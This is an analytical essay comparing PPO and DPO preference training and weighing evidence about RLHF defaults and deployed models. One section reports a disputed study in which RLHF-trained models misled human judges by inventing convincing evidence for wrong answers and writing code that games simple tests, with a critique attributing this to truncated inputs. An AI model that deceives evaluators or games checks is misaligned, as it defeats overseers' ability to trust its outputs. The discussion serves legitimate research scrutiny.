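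The study's evidence that PPO needs careful settings is stronger than its evidence that DPO is worse. On CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, ordinary DPO solved none of them and wrote meaningless code, which looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method. Model size also mattered, since neither method beat SFT on the introductory problems with a 7-billion-parameter model.

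Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer PPO that doesn't depend on tuning. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the data contain a single comparison, with A preferred to B. DPO's loss is as low as possible whenever the probability of B is zero. A policy that answers A 10 percent of the time and C 90 percent of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always answers A. In PPO, the KL penalty would rule out C, because the reference policy never gives it. The example shows that DPO allows a bad solution, but it doesn't show that training on real data would find it.

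DPO's results also depended on its setup. On a safety dataset, 55.4 percent of the DPO model's answers were safe when it started from a general instruction-tuned model. Fine-tuning that model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the figure to 71.8 percent. Four rounds of DPO on newly generated answers raised it to 99.9 percent, about the same as PPO, but the resulting model's answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

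Ivison's team found a smaller gap between the methods. PPO had the higher average on all five datasets they compared, but its overall lead across 11 benchmarks was only 0.7 points. It was 2.9 points ahead on coding and 2.5 behind on truthfulness. The gap again depended on the dataset. PPO led by 0.1 points after training on Anthropic's dialogues and by 1.2 after training on UltraFeedback, a set of model-written answers rated by GPT-4.

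Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. When they trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. The lowest average came from training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and reflected a steep drop in safety. The datasets also differed greatly in size, so the range doesn't reflect data quality alone.

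A fixed setting can distort a comparison. The team found that policies trained against a 70-billion-parameter reward model did better with a weaker KL penalty, while those trained against a smaller one didn't. Using the same coefficient for both would have made the larger reward model look less useful than it was.

None of this proves that PPO lost to DPO in the original DPO paper because it was poorly tuned, since the models, tasks and judges were different. Xu's programming experiment is better evidence of how settings affect results, because it changed PPO's configuration and kept the model and task the same.

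### A disputed finding about standard RLHF

A claim about preference training in general has to hold across many configurations. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF makes models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. Earlier researchers had mostly studied models that were deliberately made to mislead. Wen's team said that in its experiments the behavior arose unintentionally, under a "standard RLHF pipeline".

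For question answering, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team trained it with PPO, using the trlX library and two reward models. One was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, a model received a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

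People then judged 250 outputs from each model before and after training. They had three minutes to check an answer against the passage, or ten minutes to test a program.

| Setting | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
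| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed people's simple tests but contained errors.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally meant to build on this work. When they reran the question-answering experiment, the policy chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time. They found that the code cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to 482. GPT-4o rated the shortened passages insufficient to answer the question in 86 to 89 percent of cases. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all, so it couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. In the programming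 task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

They then reran the Chatbot Arena version. They gave both the policy and the reward model the whole passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 couldn't handle such long inputs, and changed the prompts to have the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70 percent, while in the original experiment it had stayed near the 50 percent expected from guessing.

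This is good evidence that the original result depended on its setup, but it doesn't show that the missing text was the whole cause. When the critics removed the text again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, yet they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell, which they call reward hacking. The new model or prompts must therefore have been enough to remove that pattern, which contradicts their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible. They also ran no human study, and a policy that is only guessing can still learn to argue more persuasively, so their results don't show whether the new models would mislead people.

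Wen's team replied in the same post that the reward model's flaws were deliberate and meant to represent judges who can't check a long article in the time they have. They hadn't prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception, so they still considered the behavior unintended. They also argued that frameworks such as trlX commonly cut long inputs short, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

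The reply is persuasive about intent but less persuasive that the setup was standard. People in Wen's study could consult the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the judges it was supposed to imitate. Chandna and colleagues add that in the earlier research Wen's team cites, judges who couldn't read the full text had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. But they are wrong to say the paper never discloses that the reward model lacked the passage. An appendix table lists the model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them, although a reader could easily miss this.

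Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Correctness improved, and the models misled people much less. This supports their view that the flawed reward caused the behavior, but it doesn't show that the flaw is typical.

The evidence still supports a narrower finding, that preference training can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward model lacks the information to verify them. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say models have misled users in real products that learned from user feedback. It is still unknown how often this happens when the reward model has adequate information. The criticism also affects the programming result less, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the critics didn't repeat that training.

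The dispute shows that a conclusion about RLHF can depend on one configuration. It is weaker evidence that inherited defaults are to blame. Cutting long inputs may be common, but nothing in the exchange shows that Wen's team copied the 482-token limit from anyone.

### Whether alternatives go untried

The evidence that defaults discourage researchers from trying alternatives is thin. The most direct evidence comes from Nathan Lambert, who wrote in the newsletter Interconnects in 2024 that companies routinely collect preferences and train on them in repeated rounds. Meta used five rounds for Llama 2 and six for Llama 3.1, and Nvidia used four for its Nemotron model. Lambert traces this approach to Anthropic's early work but says it was "largely not reproduced in the open community".

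This is an informed observer's impression rather than a count of projects, and money explains it at least as well as habit. Lambert estimates that Meta probably spent $10–20 million or more on preference data. Reusing another model's comparisons would be cheaper, but Lambert's former team at Hugging Face tried this on a small scale and failed. A university group might know that several rounds work better but be unable to pay for them.

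Researchers have also been quick to try new algorithms, such as DPO, RLOO and GRPO, and many reasoning projects have dropped the KL penalty. If defaults hold the field back, the standard test tasks are a more likely cause than the standard algorithms. For example, a method that helps only with long answers will look useless on TL;DR. Xu's dialogue results show how this could happen, but not that anyone abandoned a promising method because of it.

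Better evidence could come from counting how many projects use a method before and after a popular library adds it. A sharp rise with no new experimental results would suggest that inconvenience had kept people from using the method.

### What a full test would cost

Even researchers who distrust a default may be unable to test it. A standard PPO run took Ivison's team 60 hours, more than 95 percent of it spent generating answers. Testing every combination of three values for each of four settings would take 81 runs. Done one after another, they would take 4,860 hours, or nearly seven months, not counting repeats to measure chance variation.

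Faster runs can hide the difference a team is trying to measure. Ivison's team cut PPO's training time to 12 hours by generating answers in larger batches, but the average score fell by 0.6 points, almost as much as PPO's 0.7-point advantage over DPO. By the time the policy trained on the later answers in each batch, it had changed from the version that wrote them. The team concluded that PPO needs answers from the current policy to perform at its best. Larger batches improved results for Xu's team, so a reader who follows the advice to use a large batch also needs to know how each team divided it up.

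Chandna's team faced the same problem. Each run used eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and the team could do only one run at a time. It gives this as part of the reason it didn't test the new model and the new prompts separately. Separate tests would have shown which one removed the reward hacking.

A less demanding approach is to retune only the settings that a new method or task is likely to affect. Ivison's results suggest adjusting the KL penalty when the reward model becomes much larger, and PPO's failures on long reasoning suggest checking λ when answers become much longer. This approach would miss unexpected interactions, but it is a realistic standard for a small group. A published list of which settings were tuned and which were copied would help readers judge the rest.

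### The public recipe and deployed models

Laboratories might not use the published defaults at all. Lambert wrote in 2024 that people looking for the "default RLHF recipe" still turned to InstructGPT and other papers of that period, although the details were "far from accurate representations of reality". Lambert relied mainly on reports from Meta, Nvidia and Apple. These companies had replaced many human-written examples with model-written ones, filtered their data heavily and repeated the training over several rounds. Meta's Llama 3 team combined DPO with supervised training on the best of several generated answers, and Apple used a leave-one-out method related to RLOO.

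Lambert considers the choice of algorithm much less important than the data. Ivison's experiments support this, but Lambert is a co-author, so they aren't independent evidence. If this is right, a poor value of λ in a public library may do little damage to commercial models, whose makers can run their own tests, and public experiments are also less informative about those models. Lambert's account is from 2024, so it shows that practice had moved away from the early papers by then, but not what companies do now.

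The gap misled many outsiders about OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the supervised model in Christiano's comparison with text-davinci-003. When OpenAI announced its InstructGPT models in January 2022, it said that it used RLHF to make its models safer and more helpful. It added in a side note that the versions available to customers used a "similar but slightly different" method, which it would describe later. Many readers missed the note and assumed that text-davinci-002 had gone through the published three-stage process.

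*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) corrects an earlier post that wrongly blamed RLHF for a model's strange certainty about particular answers. The explanation seemed natural because reinforcement learning can reduce variety. The post's author discussed the behavior with dozens of people over several months, and nobody pointed out the error.

OpenAI later published an index of its models showing that text-davinci-002 was trained with supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, on human-written examples and on model outputs that labelers had given the top score, 7 out of 7. The behavior was real, but attributing it to RLHF was wrong, or at least incomplete. Jan Leike said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up the behavior by imitating them.

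In the forum thread *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* (2025), one participant argued that OpenAI had lied, or at least been extremely misleading, for ten months. Another replied that OpenAI never explicitly said the two models were the same, though it did little as an organization to correct this very easy mistake. The side note makes the charge of lying hard to sustain, but OpenAI only promised to describe the method later, so outsiders could not tell which of the published findings applied.

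Public experiments can still show what preference training can do. The over-optimization, persuasive errors and bias toward long answers seen in these experiments are reasons to test a deployed model for the same problems. Testers don't need to know how the company trained the model. Explaining the cause of a problem is harder, because a closed model's behavior may come from its pretraining data, supervised examples, other models' outputs or reinforcement learning.

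Open models are more useful than closed ones for finding out how training choices affect a model. TÜLU 2's weights and data are public, so researchers can train the same starting model in two ways and compare the results. To find out whether a closed model would respond the same way, they would need its earlier versions and a record of what its developers changed between them.
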